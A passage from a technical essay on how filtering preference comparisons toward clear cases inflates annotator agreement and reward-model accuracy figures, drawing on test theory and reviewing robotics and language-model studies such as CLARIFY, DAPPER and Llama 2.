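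The advantage also depends on when the selection happens. A researcher who tests everybody and then deletes the middle scorers saves no money and loses statistical power, because fewer cases remain. Similarly, choosing very different answers before annotation may get more usable votes for the same budget, but dropping close comparisons afterwards wastes votes the developer has already paid for.

Preacher notes that selecting extreme groups does not bias the slope of the line relating two variables, because the average outcome at each level of the selection variable stays the same. If developers dropped comparisons with similar reward model scores, annotators' ratings would correlate more strongly with the score differences, but each extra point of difference would still correspond to the same average change in rating.

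Thorndike's formula can also undo the inflation, although Preacher and colleagues found no examples of researchers using it for this. Carretta and Ree give an invented case in which a student keeps only the top and bottom fifths of a sample and finds a correlation of 0.53, which they correct to 0.27. If the scores were normally distributed and the full sample were the reference group, the formula would give about 0.39. A
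 corrected value of 0.27 implies a much narrower reference group, so the result depends heavily on which group is chosen.

Preacher argues that extreme scores, which many researchers think are the most reliable, are usually the least reliable, because tests tend to measure people in the middle more precisely and extreme scores tend to move back towards the average on a second test. This seems to contradict the constant-error formula, which gives a different answer because it assumes equal errors at every score. Both effects can occur together in votes on clear comparisons, where annotators agree on which answer is better but their votes are a poor measure of how much better it is. Five annotators would vote unanimously for the favoured answer 77% of the time if 95% of people preferred it, and almost always if 99.9% did, so a unanimous vote hardly distinguishes a large gap from an enormous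 one.

### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Medical researchers have made the same mistake with diagnostic tests. A test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it correctly identifies, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. Both are averages over the people in the study, just as held-out accuracy is an average over comparisons.

In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein asked in the *New England Journal of Medicine* why many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after a promising start. Some of the studies they reviewed had too narrow a range of ill and healthy patients, which could make both sensitivity and specificity look too high. In others, the people who interpreted the test and those who established the true diagnosis had not worked independently. This second problem resembles using the same votes to choose comparisons and to measure agreement.

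One of their two examples was the carcinoembryonic antigen test, a blood test that doctors had hoped would detect bowel cancer. *Screening for colorectal cancer* (1981) listed it among abandoned screening methods. Citizendium's *Spectrum bias* also cites urine dipstick tests as a case of early overestimates, and explains that a test can perform very well on healthy and severely ill people but miss patients whose disease is mild or early.

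Suppose a test detects 95% of advanced cancers but only 40% of early ones, and correctly clears 98% of healthy volunteers but only 80% of people with other bowel diseases. In a study of advanced cancers and healthy volunteers, the test would have a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. In a clinic where half the cancers are early and half the patients without cancer have another bowel disease, it would have a sensitivity of 67.5% and a specificity of 89%.

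Study design can produce this bias without deliberate filtering. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching text, warns about studies that recruit people with and without a disease separately. Because the researchers already know who has the disease when they recruit, they often get clearer cases than doctors see in practice. Pairing answers from a very good AI system with answers from a very poor one is much the same, since the developer has a good idea which answer will win before any annotator reads them.

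### Reward models as test takers

A second way to apply test theory is to treat the reward models as test takers and the comparisons as test questions, which psychometricians call items. A model's held-out accuracy is the share of items it gets right. Clear comparisons are easy items. They raise agreement among annotators but may do little to show which of two reward models is better, because an item that every model gets right adds the same amount to every score and cannot affect the ranking.

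Item response theory gives a measure of how useful each item is. In the two-parameter model, the probability of a correct response depends on the test taker's ability θ, the item's difficulty b and its discrimination a, which is how sharply the probability rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The curve has the same shape as the Bradley-Terry formula. The information that an item provides about ability is:

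information = a² × P × (1 − P)

With a = 1, an item that a model has a 50% chance of getting right provides 0.25 units of information, and one with a 95% chance provides 0.0475, or about a fifth as much. If two reward models differ in ability by 0.2 and the weaker one scores 50% on 1,000 items, the stronger one should score about 55%, and each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the weaker one scores 95%, the stronger one should score about 95.9%, and each standard error is about 0.7 points. The 0.9-point difference would be much easier to mistake for chance than the 5-point difference.

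Two features of preference data weaken this result. The first is guessing. The two-parameter model assumes that a very weak test taker almost always gets an item wrong, but a reward model that cannot judge a comparison at all will still pick the right answer half the time. A third parameter can set the lowest possible probability at 0.5, which changes the information considerably:

| Probability of a correct choice | Information without guessing | Information with guessing |
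|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When the formula accounts for guessing, the most informative items are those the model gets right about 81% of the time. Items at 95% provide nearly half as much information, so clear comparisons lose less of their value than the simpler formula without guessing implies. Items at 99% provide hardly any information under either formula.

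The second feature is noise in the labels. On close comparisons, as the earlier example showed, even a much better reward model will match only slightly more single votes. Let p again be the share of annotators who prefer the favoured answer, q the rate at which the model picks it, and A the model's accuracy on single votes. If q follows the two-parameter curve with a = 1, the information from one labelled comparison is:

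information = ((2p − 1) × q × (1 − q))² / (A × (1 − A))

For the clear, middling and close groups in the earlier example, this gives 0.021, 0.028 and 0.002. Middling comparisons therefore provide the most information and close ones almost none. But if developers collected enough votes to be certain which answer people favoured, the information would be q × (1 − q), or 0.05, 0.16 and 0.24. The close group would then provide about five times as much information as the clear group. How much developers can learn about reward models from a close comparison thus depends heavily on how many people have judged it.

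Gulliksen (1951) showed in *Effect of Group Heterogeneity on Item Parameters* that most measures of item difficulty and validity change with the average and variance of the group taking the test. A set of comparisons that separated one generation of reward models well may therefore be too easy for ranking the next.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Preference votes differ from test scores in several ways that make the correction formulas unsafe. Most basically, a vote has only two possible values. Votes on shuffled answers split about evenly with or without close comparisons, so their standard deviation doesn't change, u equals 1, and the constant-error formula gives no change in reliability. But in the example with normally distributed gaps, removing close comparisons raises the agreement rate from 0.70 to 0.91. NCME's *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work on testing, warns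 that changing the score scale can markedly change reliability results, especially if the transformation is nonlinear. Reducing a graded judgement to a choice between two answers is an extreme case of such a transformation.

The error in a vote also depends on the gap between the two responses. Its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of annotators who prefer a given response. This is 0.25 when annotators split evenly and 0.0475 when 95% of them agree. Dropping close comparisons therefore removes much of the error and also increases the true variance. In the same example, chance-corrected agreement between votes doubles from 0.41 to 0.83, while the reliability of the graded ratings rises only from 0.60 to 0.79.

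Using the ratings themselves to choose comparisons creates a different problem. A high test score partly reflects luck, so people who pass a cut-off have positive errors on average, and those with the lowest true scores needed the largest errors to pass. In an example from Hunter and colleagues, true scores and errors have a correlation of −0.47 after such selection. They conclude that reliability can't be defined in the selected group, because its definition requires the two to be uncorrelated. If developers keep only the comparisons rated at either extreme, the correlation becomes positive, because extreme ratings tend to combine a large true gap between the responses with an error in the same direction.

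Selecting on a combination of two scores can have an even larger effect. In *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007) simulated 1,000 people with two test scores that correlated at 0.50. Among the half with the highest totals, the correlation was only 0.05, because anyone with a low score on one test needed a high score on the other to qualify. Keeping both the highest and lowest totals raises the correlation instead. If two annotators' ratings have a reliability of 0.60 and developers keep comparisons whose summed rating lies more than one standard deviation from zero, the correlation between those ratings rises to 0.82. Ratings of the same comparisons by two new annotators would correlate at only 0.76.

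Range restriction can even raise a correlation when the scatter or the shape of the relationship differs across the range. Carretta and Ree cite a 1972 paper by Joseph Levin on this possibility. It could easily happen in preference data because annotators want different things. Suppose all annotators value accuracy, but half like long answers and half like short ones. Pairing only answers of similar length would make the answers more alike, yet annotators would agree more because they judge the remaining differences the same way. Like the Bradley-Terry model, classical test theory can't distinguish people who want different things from people who are unsure.

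### How well corrections work

Corrections for range restriction are fairly accurate when researchers know how the selection happened. Carretta and Ree describe a 1994 study by Held and Foley of 147,288 US Navy test records. Held and Foley varied the share of applicants selected from 10% to 100% and compared each corrected correlation with the true one. Every corrected correlation was closer to the true value than the uncorrected one was, though the corrections were less accurate when selection was very strict.

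Results are much worse when researchers choose the wrong correction. Sackett and colleagues found a surprisingly low correlation of 0.13 between scores on science knowledge and general cognitive ability among 1,787 students who had passed entrance exams for medical and dental schools in Belgium. Both tests had counted towards the total that decided admission. Correcting for selection on that total raised the correlation to 0.46, but the usual formula for direct selection would have raised it only to 0.16.

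Sackett (2021) notes that researchers in personnel selection rarely know how much range restriction affected each study, so they usually rely on a distribution of estimates. Hunter and colleagues proposed a correction method that needs less information about the selection variable, and estimated that earlier analyses had understated the correlation between mental ability and job performance by about 25%. But *Revisiting Case IV* argues that the method rests on an untestable assumption about how the selection variable relates to performance, and that earlier simulations did not show the full extent of the resulting bias. AI developers can instead measure the unselected pool directly if they keep the comparisons they reject.

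Simulations with binary responses also favour collecting new data. Fife, Mendoza and Terry (2012), in *The Assessment of Reliability Under Range Restriction*, simulated tests of right-or-wrong items and compared three estimates of reliability, with and without correction, at different levels of selection. Two estimates, based on how consistently people answered the items within a single test, performed well only when selection was indirect. Test–retest reliability, which comes from giving the same people the test again, was usually the best of the three. All the estimates became less precise under range restriction, by more than the smaller sample alone would explain. The study did not cover range enhancement, and its tests had many items, whereas a comparison may have only two or three votes. Still, a second round of votes on the same comparisons is the preference-data counterpart of a retest,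 and it avoids the errors caused by reusing the votes that selected them.

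## The case for asking clear questions

Many developers select clear comparisons on purpose, and they have a good case for it. People struggle to judge two nearly identical options, so their answers are mostly noise. Labelling budgets are limited, so collecting votes on such pairs leaves fewer for questions people can answer.

### What a vote can teach

It's easy to underestimate how many votes a close comparison needs. Suppose a developer wants a 95% chance of finding out which of two answers most annotators prefer. If 95% of annotators prefer the same answer, one vote is enough. If 75% do, the developer needs the majority of nine votes. If only 55% do, the developer needs the majority of about 270 votes, which would be enough to settle about 270 comparisons with 95% agreement.

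Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate how many votes it takes to estimate the share of annotators who prefer one answer to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. It takes 35 votes when 90% of annotators prefer the same answer and 97 when they split evenly. The researchers consider this workload unacceptable and filter the data instead.

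Clear comparisons can waste money too, because a vote teaches a reward model nothing if the model could already predict it. Suppose two reward models fit all the votes so far equally well, and a developer wants to know which is right. Choosing between them takes one bit of information, and a single vote provides the following amounts on average:

| Prediction of one model | Prediction of the other | Information from one vote |
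|---|---|---|
| 95% choose A | 95% choose B | 0.71 bits |
| 55% choose A | 55% choose B | 0.007 bits |
| 95% choose A | 95% choose A | 0 bits |

The most useful comparisons are easy for people to answer but hard for the developer to predict. Developers often look for them by training several reward models and picking the pairs on which the models disagree. This also selects pairs that people can't rank, because reward models disagree on those too.

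### How CLARIFY selects comparisons

Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, try to combine the two requirements in robotics. Annotators in this field watch two short clips of a simulated robot and choose the one that does the task better. As in RLHF, a reward model learns from the choices and then guides the robot's training. All the clips come from a fixed set of recordings, so the method can choose which clips to pair but can't make new ones. It works in five steps:

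1. Annotators judge a batch of random pairs. They choose a clip or skip the pair because the clips are too similar. The reward model trains only on the choices, but the method also keeps a record of the skips.
2. A neural network converts each clip into an embedding, a list of numbers that acts as a position in space. Training moves two clips apart if annotators could choose between them and closer together if they skipped.
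3. This rule ignores which clip won, and on its own it can collapse similar clips into a single point. A second rule takes two answered pairs at a time. It moves the two winners towards each other, the two losers towards each other, and the winners away from the losers.
4. The method estimates from the labels so far what share of pairs at each distance annotators could answer. It then draws new pairs by rejection sampling, which means proposing pairs at random and keeping some more often than others. A pair at a distance where 80% were clear is almost three times as likely to survive as one where 60% were.
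5. From the surviving pairs, the method picks those on which several reward models disagree most. Annotators judge these, and the cycle repeats.

Mu and colleagues used human labellers to compare CLARIFY with OPRL, an earlier method that picks pairs by model disagreement alone. The task, walker-walk, was to make a two-legged robot walk. They ran each method three times, with a different random seed and 100 labels for each run.

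| Result | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons that labellers answered | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Answers that matched the simulator's true reward | 87.1% | 66.7% |
| Return, the trained robot's total true reward | 421 | 266 |

At these rates, 100 comparisons would produce about 55 correct labels and 8 wrong ones with CLARIFY, and 36 correct and 18 wrong with OPRL. The evidence is thin, since there were only three runs and the researchers did the labelling themselves. The ten-point difference in the share of comparisons answered is only slightly larger than the typical variation between runs. The difference in return is about three times the typical variation, so it is harder to dismiss. Neither robot came close to the return of 830 that the same training method reached with the true reward.

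Tests with a scripted annotator, which skips a pair when the true rewards are close, show that disagreement alone is a poor way to choose comparisons. Across four tasks, it could answer 13% to 32% of OPRL's comparisons, compared with 36% to 50% for a basic reward-learning method and 47% to 76% for CLARIFY.

But selecting too strongly for clarity can hurt performance. Mu and colleagues also tried taking only pairs from the distances where clear comparisons were most common. With the scripted annotator, the robot's success rate fell from 77.5% to 61.3% at turning a dial, and from 68.0% to 48.6% at sweeping an object into a target. They suspect the selected pairs were too similar. An annotator can answer such pairs easily, but the answers add little after the first few.

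### How often people cannot choose

In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) measured how similar two robot behaviours must be before people can't tell which is better. Five people watched a reference video of a four-legged robot, then two other videos, and chose the one closer to the reference in body height and tilt. They could also answer "Can't decide". Each person judged the same 105 comparisons.

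When the two robots were almost equally close to the reference, people could not decide in about 60% of cases. That share fell as the difference grew, and above 0.4 on the researchers' scale people always chose. But when people chose, they were right more than 80% of the time, even at the smallest differences.

This weakens the claim that answers about close pairs are mostly noise. If the undecided 60% had been forced to guess, overall accuracy would have been only about 62%. Much of the noise comes from forcing a choice, and a skip option can remove that noise without anyone discarding close pairs in advance.

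DAPPER trains a new robot controller from scratch in each round so that the behaviours differ more. It also learns to predict which pairs people can tell apart, and favours those. In the main tests, with a simulated annotator, it needed fewer comparisons than earlier methods. It still beat the basic method when the simulated annotator could tell every pair apart, so part of its advantage came from more varied behaviour. Favouring the clearest pairs too strongly made learning less efficient, as it did in CLARIFY.

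In another test, Kadokawa and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the annotator. Its choices were right 61.9% of the time on the basic method's comparisons and 84.7% on DAPPER's. GPT-5 had the same instructions both times, so the higher accuracy came from easier comparisons.

In both robotics studies, the main result is the behaviour of the trained robot, which the simulator measures directly. Selecting clear comparisons could improve that behaviour, but it could not make the final test easier.

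### Selecting training data for language models

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this kind for language models. It used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people chose between chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders. For each comparison, they averaged how far the models scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. They call this average "preference strength", although it comes from models and not from annotators' ratings. It was negative for about a quarter of the comparisons, meaning the models scored the rejected answer higher on average.

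They then sorted the comparisons by strength and trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data:

- Models trained on either of the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing.
- Models trained on the next two tenths were right about half the time.
- Models trained on the remaining tenths did much better, but the strongest tenth was not the best on its own. The researchers think that it taught the model superficial patterns.

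Flipping the labels in the weakest fifth of the data made it useful for training. Random labels would have stayed useless after flipping, so these labels contained a consistent signal that contradicted the majority. They could be mistakes, or the annotators may have wanted something different.

The researchers held out a tenth of the dataset for validation and describe no filter on it for this experiment. But when they compared ways of cleaning the training data, they used three versions of the validation set: one with the original human labels, one with labels from GPT-4, and one filtered to keep only the comparisons on which those labels agreed. Models trained on uncleaned data were the most accurate on the original labels, while models trained on cleaned data were steadier and did better overall across the three versions. The researchers conclude that the models trained on uncleaned data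 had fitted noise. Still, which training method looks best depends on which test comparisons they keep.

They also found that the models differed mainly on ambiguous or possibly mislabelled validation comparisons. A test with only clear comparisons would therefore have hidden most of the differences between the training methods. Filtering a test set by their measure of strength would also be circular. A negative value means that the models' scores contradict the human label, so removing those comparisons removes the models' errors.

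#### The Preference Difference filter

Lin and colleagues use a similar filter on the same dataset. They train a reward model on all the data and use it to calculate each comparison's Preference Difference, which is the size of the gap between the two answers' scores, regardless of which answer the annotator chose. They then train a second reward model on the comparisons with the largest gaps.

Their mathematical argument starts from the fact that one vote treats the favoured answer as everybody's choice. If a share p of annotators would choose that answer, the squared error in the training loss for one comparison is:

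squared error = (1 − p)² × (difference between the two scores)²

The two factors are linked, because a high p goes with a large score difference. Lin and colleagues average them separately and conclude that a high p keeps the error small. If the scores are accurate, however, the error is 0.008 at p = 0.55, 0.075 at p = 0.75 and 0.022 at p = 0.95, so close comparisons distort the loss least. The argument works better for the slope of the loss, which determines how far training moves the scores. The error in the slope is 1 − p, which is 0.45 for a close comparison (p = 0.55) and 0.05 for a clear one (p = 0.95).

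Lin and colleagues tested the filtered and unfiltered reward models on a random sample of 1,000 comparisons, with no filter for clarity, and found similar accuracy. They also report that filtering raised "calibrated accuracy", which is the average probability that the model assigns to the chosen answer. Since actual accuracy did not rise, the model became more confident without being right more often.

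The filter did seem to help the language models that they trained with these reward models. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each language model's answer to the human-chosen answer in the test set:

| Language model | Reward model trained on all data | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
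| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

Each subset result is the best of several subset sizes on the same test, which gives the subsets an advantage over the full data. Comparing filtered subsets with random ones is fairer, and the filtered subsets score 6 to 9 points higher. Keeping 50% to 60% of the data generally worked best. Lin and colleagues believe that stricter filtering taught the reward model an oversimplified version of people's preferences.

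#### Selecting by a small model's confidence

In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) train a small language model on a portion of the human choices, usually 30%, and use it as the annotator for the rest. They then train a larger model on the small model's most confident labels, those with the largest gap between its two scores. Training on the most confident 30% generally worked better than training on all of the small model's labels or on the human labels.

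The comparison with human labels replaces the annotator and also removes the closest comparisons, so it doesn't show that the small model judges better than people. The small models matched human choices only 63% to 69% of the time.

Afzali and colleagues did not test the larger models on held-out human choices, so the main experiments had no filtered test set. Instead, they used a separate reward model to measure how often the larger model's answers scored higher after preference training than before. They ran each experiment once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

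### Why studies of easy and hard examples disagree

Other studies seem to disagree about which examples are best for training. Several use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that removing difficult comparisons improved DPO for four models on two datasets, with a larger benefit on the dataset with known labelling errors. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead recommends training on difficult comparisons, and keeps the 10% with the smallest implicit reward gaps.

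Different sources of labels may explain part of this conflict. Three of the four datasets in the study that favours small gaps are synthetic. The argument that people give noisy answers to close questions may not apply to labels that didn't come from people.

Researchers also mean different things by "hard". In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) found that training on the hardest 10% of examples worked best for reasoning tasks. They counted a problem as hard if the model often failed it before training. A hard mathematics problem can still have one correct answer, so its label need not be noisy.

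The effect of difficult pairs also depends on the training method. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (2026), difficult pairs often harmed DPO but helped when the model instead learned to imitate the chosen answer. The chosen answer in a close comparison may be very good even if annotators can't tell whether it is better than the other.

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to separate difficulty from these other influences. They assumed access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the truth, and measured difficulty by the gap between its scores for the two answers. Easier comparisons consistently gave better results for reward models, DPO and a reinforcement learning method, especially with smaller models. The advantage remained when they made the score estimates noisy. Training on only the easiest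 20% often matched or beat training on all the data. It is unclear from the abstract whether they also filtered the test comparisons.

This result strongly supports training on easy examples when one set of scores is right for everybody. But an oracle rules out annotators wanting different things, so the result can't show whether it is safe to discard comparisons that people contest for that reason. Gooding and Mansoor's study of human votes is less favourable to strict selection, since their best reward model was trained on comparisons with a range of agreement levels.

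### From a better model to a reported accuracy

Developers have a good reason to select their training data if selection produces a better robot or chatbot. That doesn't justify treating accuracy on the selected comparisons as accuracy on comparisons in general, because test data has to resemble the comparisons that an accuracy claim covers.

In the CLARIFY test, labellers were 87.1% accurate on the 63.3% of comparisons that they answered. If they had guessed on the rest, their accuracy would have been about 73%, compared with 59% for OPRL. Even the 73% applies only to pairs that CLARIFY selected, so it is weak evidence of how well the same people would judge randomly paired clips.

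Lin and colleagues got better language models by filtering the training data, but their reward models' accuracy on an unfiltered test set hardly changed. If they had filtered the test set the same way, accuracy would probably have risen for every reward model, including the one trained on all the data. In a sample of 512 training comparisons, GPT-4 matched the human label 83% of the time for the fifth of comparisons with the largest score gaps, but less than half the time for the fifth with the smallest.

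A developer may still care most about clear comparisons. Meta's developers, for instance, thought that accuracy on pairs of distinct responses mattered most for improving their chat model. That is a reason to report accuracy on those pairs, but not to treat it as an estimate of accuracy on the whole pool.

### Keeping weak preferences

Developers can also give close comparisons less influence without discarding them. Afzali and colleagues tried this by multiplying each comparison's training loss by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is 0 when the small model gives both answers the same score and approaches 1 as the model becomes more confident. Over six tests, weighting averaged 72.3% on their measure, compared with 68.5% for keeping only the 30% of comparisons the model was most confident about and 67.5% for keeping 40%. Weighting also requires no cut-off, and the best cut-off varied between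 datasets.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses weak preferences to teach the reward model how far apart two answers' scores should be. It ranks comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and trains the model to produce score gaps in the same order. Each ranking ends with an item whose gap is fixed at zero, which also trains the model to score every chosen answer above the rejected one.

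Suppose four annotators are unanimous on one comparison and split 3–1 on another. A reward model gives the unanimous comparison a gap of 1.7 and the split one a gap of 0.5. ResponseRank calculates the probability of the correct ranking as follows:

P = e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 0.42

If the model assigned the two gaps in the wrong order, the probability would be 0.17. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training would give both cases the same loss, because the gaps are the same size and the chosen answers score higher in each. With only one comparison in the ranking, ResponseRank is identical to Bradley-Terry training.

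Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations for each comparison, and repeated the training with 30 random seeds. They measured the results on MultiPref's test set and on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models. Ranking by annotator agreement raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points over Bradley-Terry training, and matched Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons. Ranking by whether annotators called a preference "slight" or "clear" added only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. Response times did not help, possibly because annotators also had to answer other questions about each comparison.

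Even random rankings improved accuracy on MultiPref's test set, so some of the gain there came from the training method rather than from information about strength. Random rankings did not help on RewardBench 2, which makes the 3.0-point gain there more convincing.

The best version of ResponseRank needs several votes on each comparison, so a developer with a limited budget must still choose between four votes on one comparison and one vote on each of four. The method also discards ties, so the reward model learns from slight preferences but not from the pairs that annotators found hardest to separate. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that future versions could use ties as evidence of a small difference.

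## The case that published figures depend on which comparisons were kept

An agreement rate or held-out accuracy in a paper's abstract means little unless the reader knows the mix of comparisons it was measured on. Gooding and Mansoor make this argument about agreement, which they treat as depending partly on the comparison itself. The summarisation data with the 11–11 split also contains a pair for which all 22 votes went to the same summary.

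### How 972 judgements became 291

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is a good test of the argument because it reports the number of comparisons after every step. It studies whether people prefer a chatbot's answers when the chatbot uses stored facts about them. Participants supplied queries from their own ChatGPT histories. One of three language models answered each query twice, once with nine stored facts about the participant and once without, and the participant chose between the two answers. A small reward model was then trained to predict these choices from about a dozen features, such as the relative length of the answers and whether their assumptions about the participant were justified.

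To pick 15 of each participant's 100 candidate pairs, the researchers had a language model rank them by how substantial the differences were and whether the stored facts could explain them. After participants had judged these pairs, the researchers narrowed the data further:

| Judgements | Number |
|---|---|
| Collected, not counting repeats | 972 |
| Left after quality checks | 821 |
| Left after removing ties | 673 |
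| Rated "much better" | 291 |

The quality checks removed incomplete pairs and the work of people who failed attention tests, criteria that may have little to do with how close the answers were. But the initial ranking and the last two cuts all favour clear comparisons. The cuts removed 148 ties and 382 slight preferences, leaving 35% of the usable judgements. Since only 15 of every 100 candidate pairs reached participants, the final set represents about 5% of the candidates.

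The reward model predicted 72.8% of the 291 choices, with a margin of error of about five points. Always picking the answer without stored facts would have been right 55.0% of the time. The paper and its appendices give no accuracy for the 382 slight preferences. If the model had been right on half of them, its accuracy across all 673 decisive judgements would have been 60%, and if it had been right on 60% of them, 65.5%. These are rough guesses, because the researchers also left slight preferences out of the training data, and a model trained on them might do better or worse.

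Accuracy rose to 88.8% on the quarter of comparisons (about 73) where the model was most confident. The results at other cut-offs imply accuracies of about 79%, 61% and 63% on the remaining quarters, from most to least confident. The model was therefore right only about 62% of the time on the less confident half, even though participants had called one answer "much better" in every comparison.

Selecting by the model's confidence is easier to defend than selecting by the participants' ratings, because a developer knows the model's confidence before anyone votes and can use the model only when that confidence is high. Nobody knows in advance which pairs a user would rate "much better". In real use, some of the model's confident predictions would be for pairs that users rate as ties or slight preferences, so 88.8% probably overestimates how often those predictions would be right.

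#### The evidence for dropping slight preferences

The researchers dropped slight preferences because people seemed less consistent about them. In the earlier retest, participants repeated 73.9% of their 46 "much better" choices and 58.6% of their 29 "slightly better" ones. With so few comparisons, the 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points, so slight preferences could be far less stable than strong ones or just as stable. The measure also counts a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" as a failure to repeat the choice, even though the change is small.

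The researchers describe the model's 72.8% as approaching the retest figure of 73.9%. But a repeat rate of 73.9% allows an accuracy of up to about 85% under the earlier formula for the human ceiling, if chance variation in the two sessions is unrelated. The model may therefore have more room to improve than the 1.1-point gap between the two figures.

#### The mix of language models

The result also depends on which language models wrote the answers:

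| Language model | Comparisons | Accuracy of the reward model | Accuracy of always picking the more popular version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 110 | 66.0% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 136 | 75.0% | 70.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 45 | 82.2% | 75.6% |

Participants usually preferred Gemini's answers without stored facts and Claude's answers with them. Someone who knew only which language model had written the answers, and always picked its more popular version, would have been right in 187 of the 291 cases, or 64.3%. The reward model beats that baseline by 8.5 points, compared with 17.8 points for the 55.0% baseline. Its reported accuracy also depends on the mix of language models, and would have been 74.4% if each had supplied a third of the comparisons.

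The researchers deserve credit for disclosing the screening, the counts, the reason for each cut and the small retest. Their conclusion describes the 72.8% as accuracy on "clear-preference comparisons", although the abstract omits that qualification. The selection doesn't weaken their finding that existing automatic judges predict users' choices poorly. GPT-5.2 was right on 58.1% of the 291 comparisons, and it is unlikely to do better on comparisons where users had only a slight preference.

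### Accuracy at each preference strength in Llama 2

Meta published a breakdown of this kind in 2023. Touvron and colleagues trained one reward model to judge helpfulness and another to judge safety, and reported how often each matched annotators at every level of preference strength:

| Annotator's rating | Safety model on safety pairs | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on helpfulness pairs |
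|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% | 64.6% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% | 57.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% | 53.8% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| All | 64.5% | 63.2% | 56.2% |

If Meta had kept only the pairs with the strongest preference rating, "significantly better", it could have reported 94.3% accuracy for the safety model instead of 64.5%. The overall averages are low because these pairs were uncommon. Given those averages, they can have made up at most 24% of the safety test and 33% of the helpfulness test.

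Overall accuracy also understates the difference between the two reward models. The safety model was more accurate on safety pairs than the helpfulness model was on helpfulness pairs at every preference strength. The gap was almost 14 points for the strongest preferences but only 1.3 points overall. This is possible only if weak preferences made up a larger share of the safety test than of the helpfulness test. With the helpfulness test's mix of preference strengths, the safety model would have scored about 68% or 69%.

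Selection can also change the apparent gap between two models. On the same helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness model beat the safety model by 16 points where annotators had a strong preference, by 2.5 points where they were unsure, and by 7 points overall. A developer who tested only on pairs with strong preferences would report a gap more than twice as large as the overall one.

The choice of dataset had a similar effect. The helpfulness model scored 63.2% on Meta's helpfulness pairs, 72.0% on a set from Anthropic, 75.5% on OpenAI's summaries and 80.0% on a Stanford collection. Meta's pairs came from variants of its own chat model, so the two answers in a pair may often have been similar. The datasets also differ in subject and labelling, so close comparisons may explain only part of the spread. Because scores vary this much between datasets, comparing one laboratory's 80% with another's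 63% could easily lead to the wrong conclusion about their reward models.

Meta's developers thought accuracy mattered most on pairs of distinct responses, and they report that annotators also agree more often on these pairs. Readers who care more about other pairs can use the other rows.

### Hard and easy summaries

Agreement among people varies in the same way. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the source of the data that Gooding and Mansoor later used, reports that its researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest. The hardest paired two summaries sampled from a single trained model at a high randomness setting, and the easiest paired a summary from an earlier model with one written by a person. If the order of the summaries was random, chance agreement was 50%, so kappa doubled from 0.30 to 0.60 within the same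 team. Even the 65% leaves out some very close cases, because the researchers excluded any comparison on which either person was indifferent.

The researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Discussion can correct real mistakes, but the judgements that follow are no longer independent, so the 95% measures something different from the 65% and the 80%.

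These figures suggest that a project's agreement rate could fall as its language model improves. Early comparisons may include clumsy summaries that are easy to reject, while later ones pair two good summaries from the same model. To check whether annotators' standards were shifting, the researchers tracked how often annotators preferred the earlier model's summaries to human-written ones, a comparison that most batches included. That share stayed roughly constant, so they had little sign of a shift.

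The project's main estimate of annotator quality also came from a subset. On pairs of summaries from one early model, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The researchers used this subset because it had the most labels from their own team, not because its comparisons were clearer. Across the data used to train the reward model, they estimated that annotators agreed with them 73% of the time. The subset's estimate of annotator-researcher agreement was four points higher, which is within the combined margins of error.

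The researchers did select for clarity when choosing between reward models. Annotators had rated their confidence on a nine-point scale, and for each annotator the researchers calculated a cut-off above which they expected the annotator's labels to agree with their own 80% of the time. Only labels above the cut-off went into the validation set. Filtering the training data, by contrast, generally reduced the reward model's accuracy. Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than dropping them, and removing annotators with poorer agreement did not help. This reverses the usual case for selection, in which developers filter the training data and test on everything.

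### Dropping ties in MT-Bench

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots, and the source of the GPT-4 figures given earlier. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* also measured how often people agreed with one another. These are the results for the first part of each question, with the same correction for chance:

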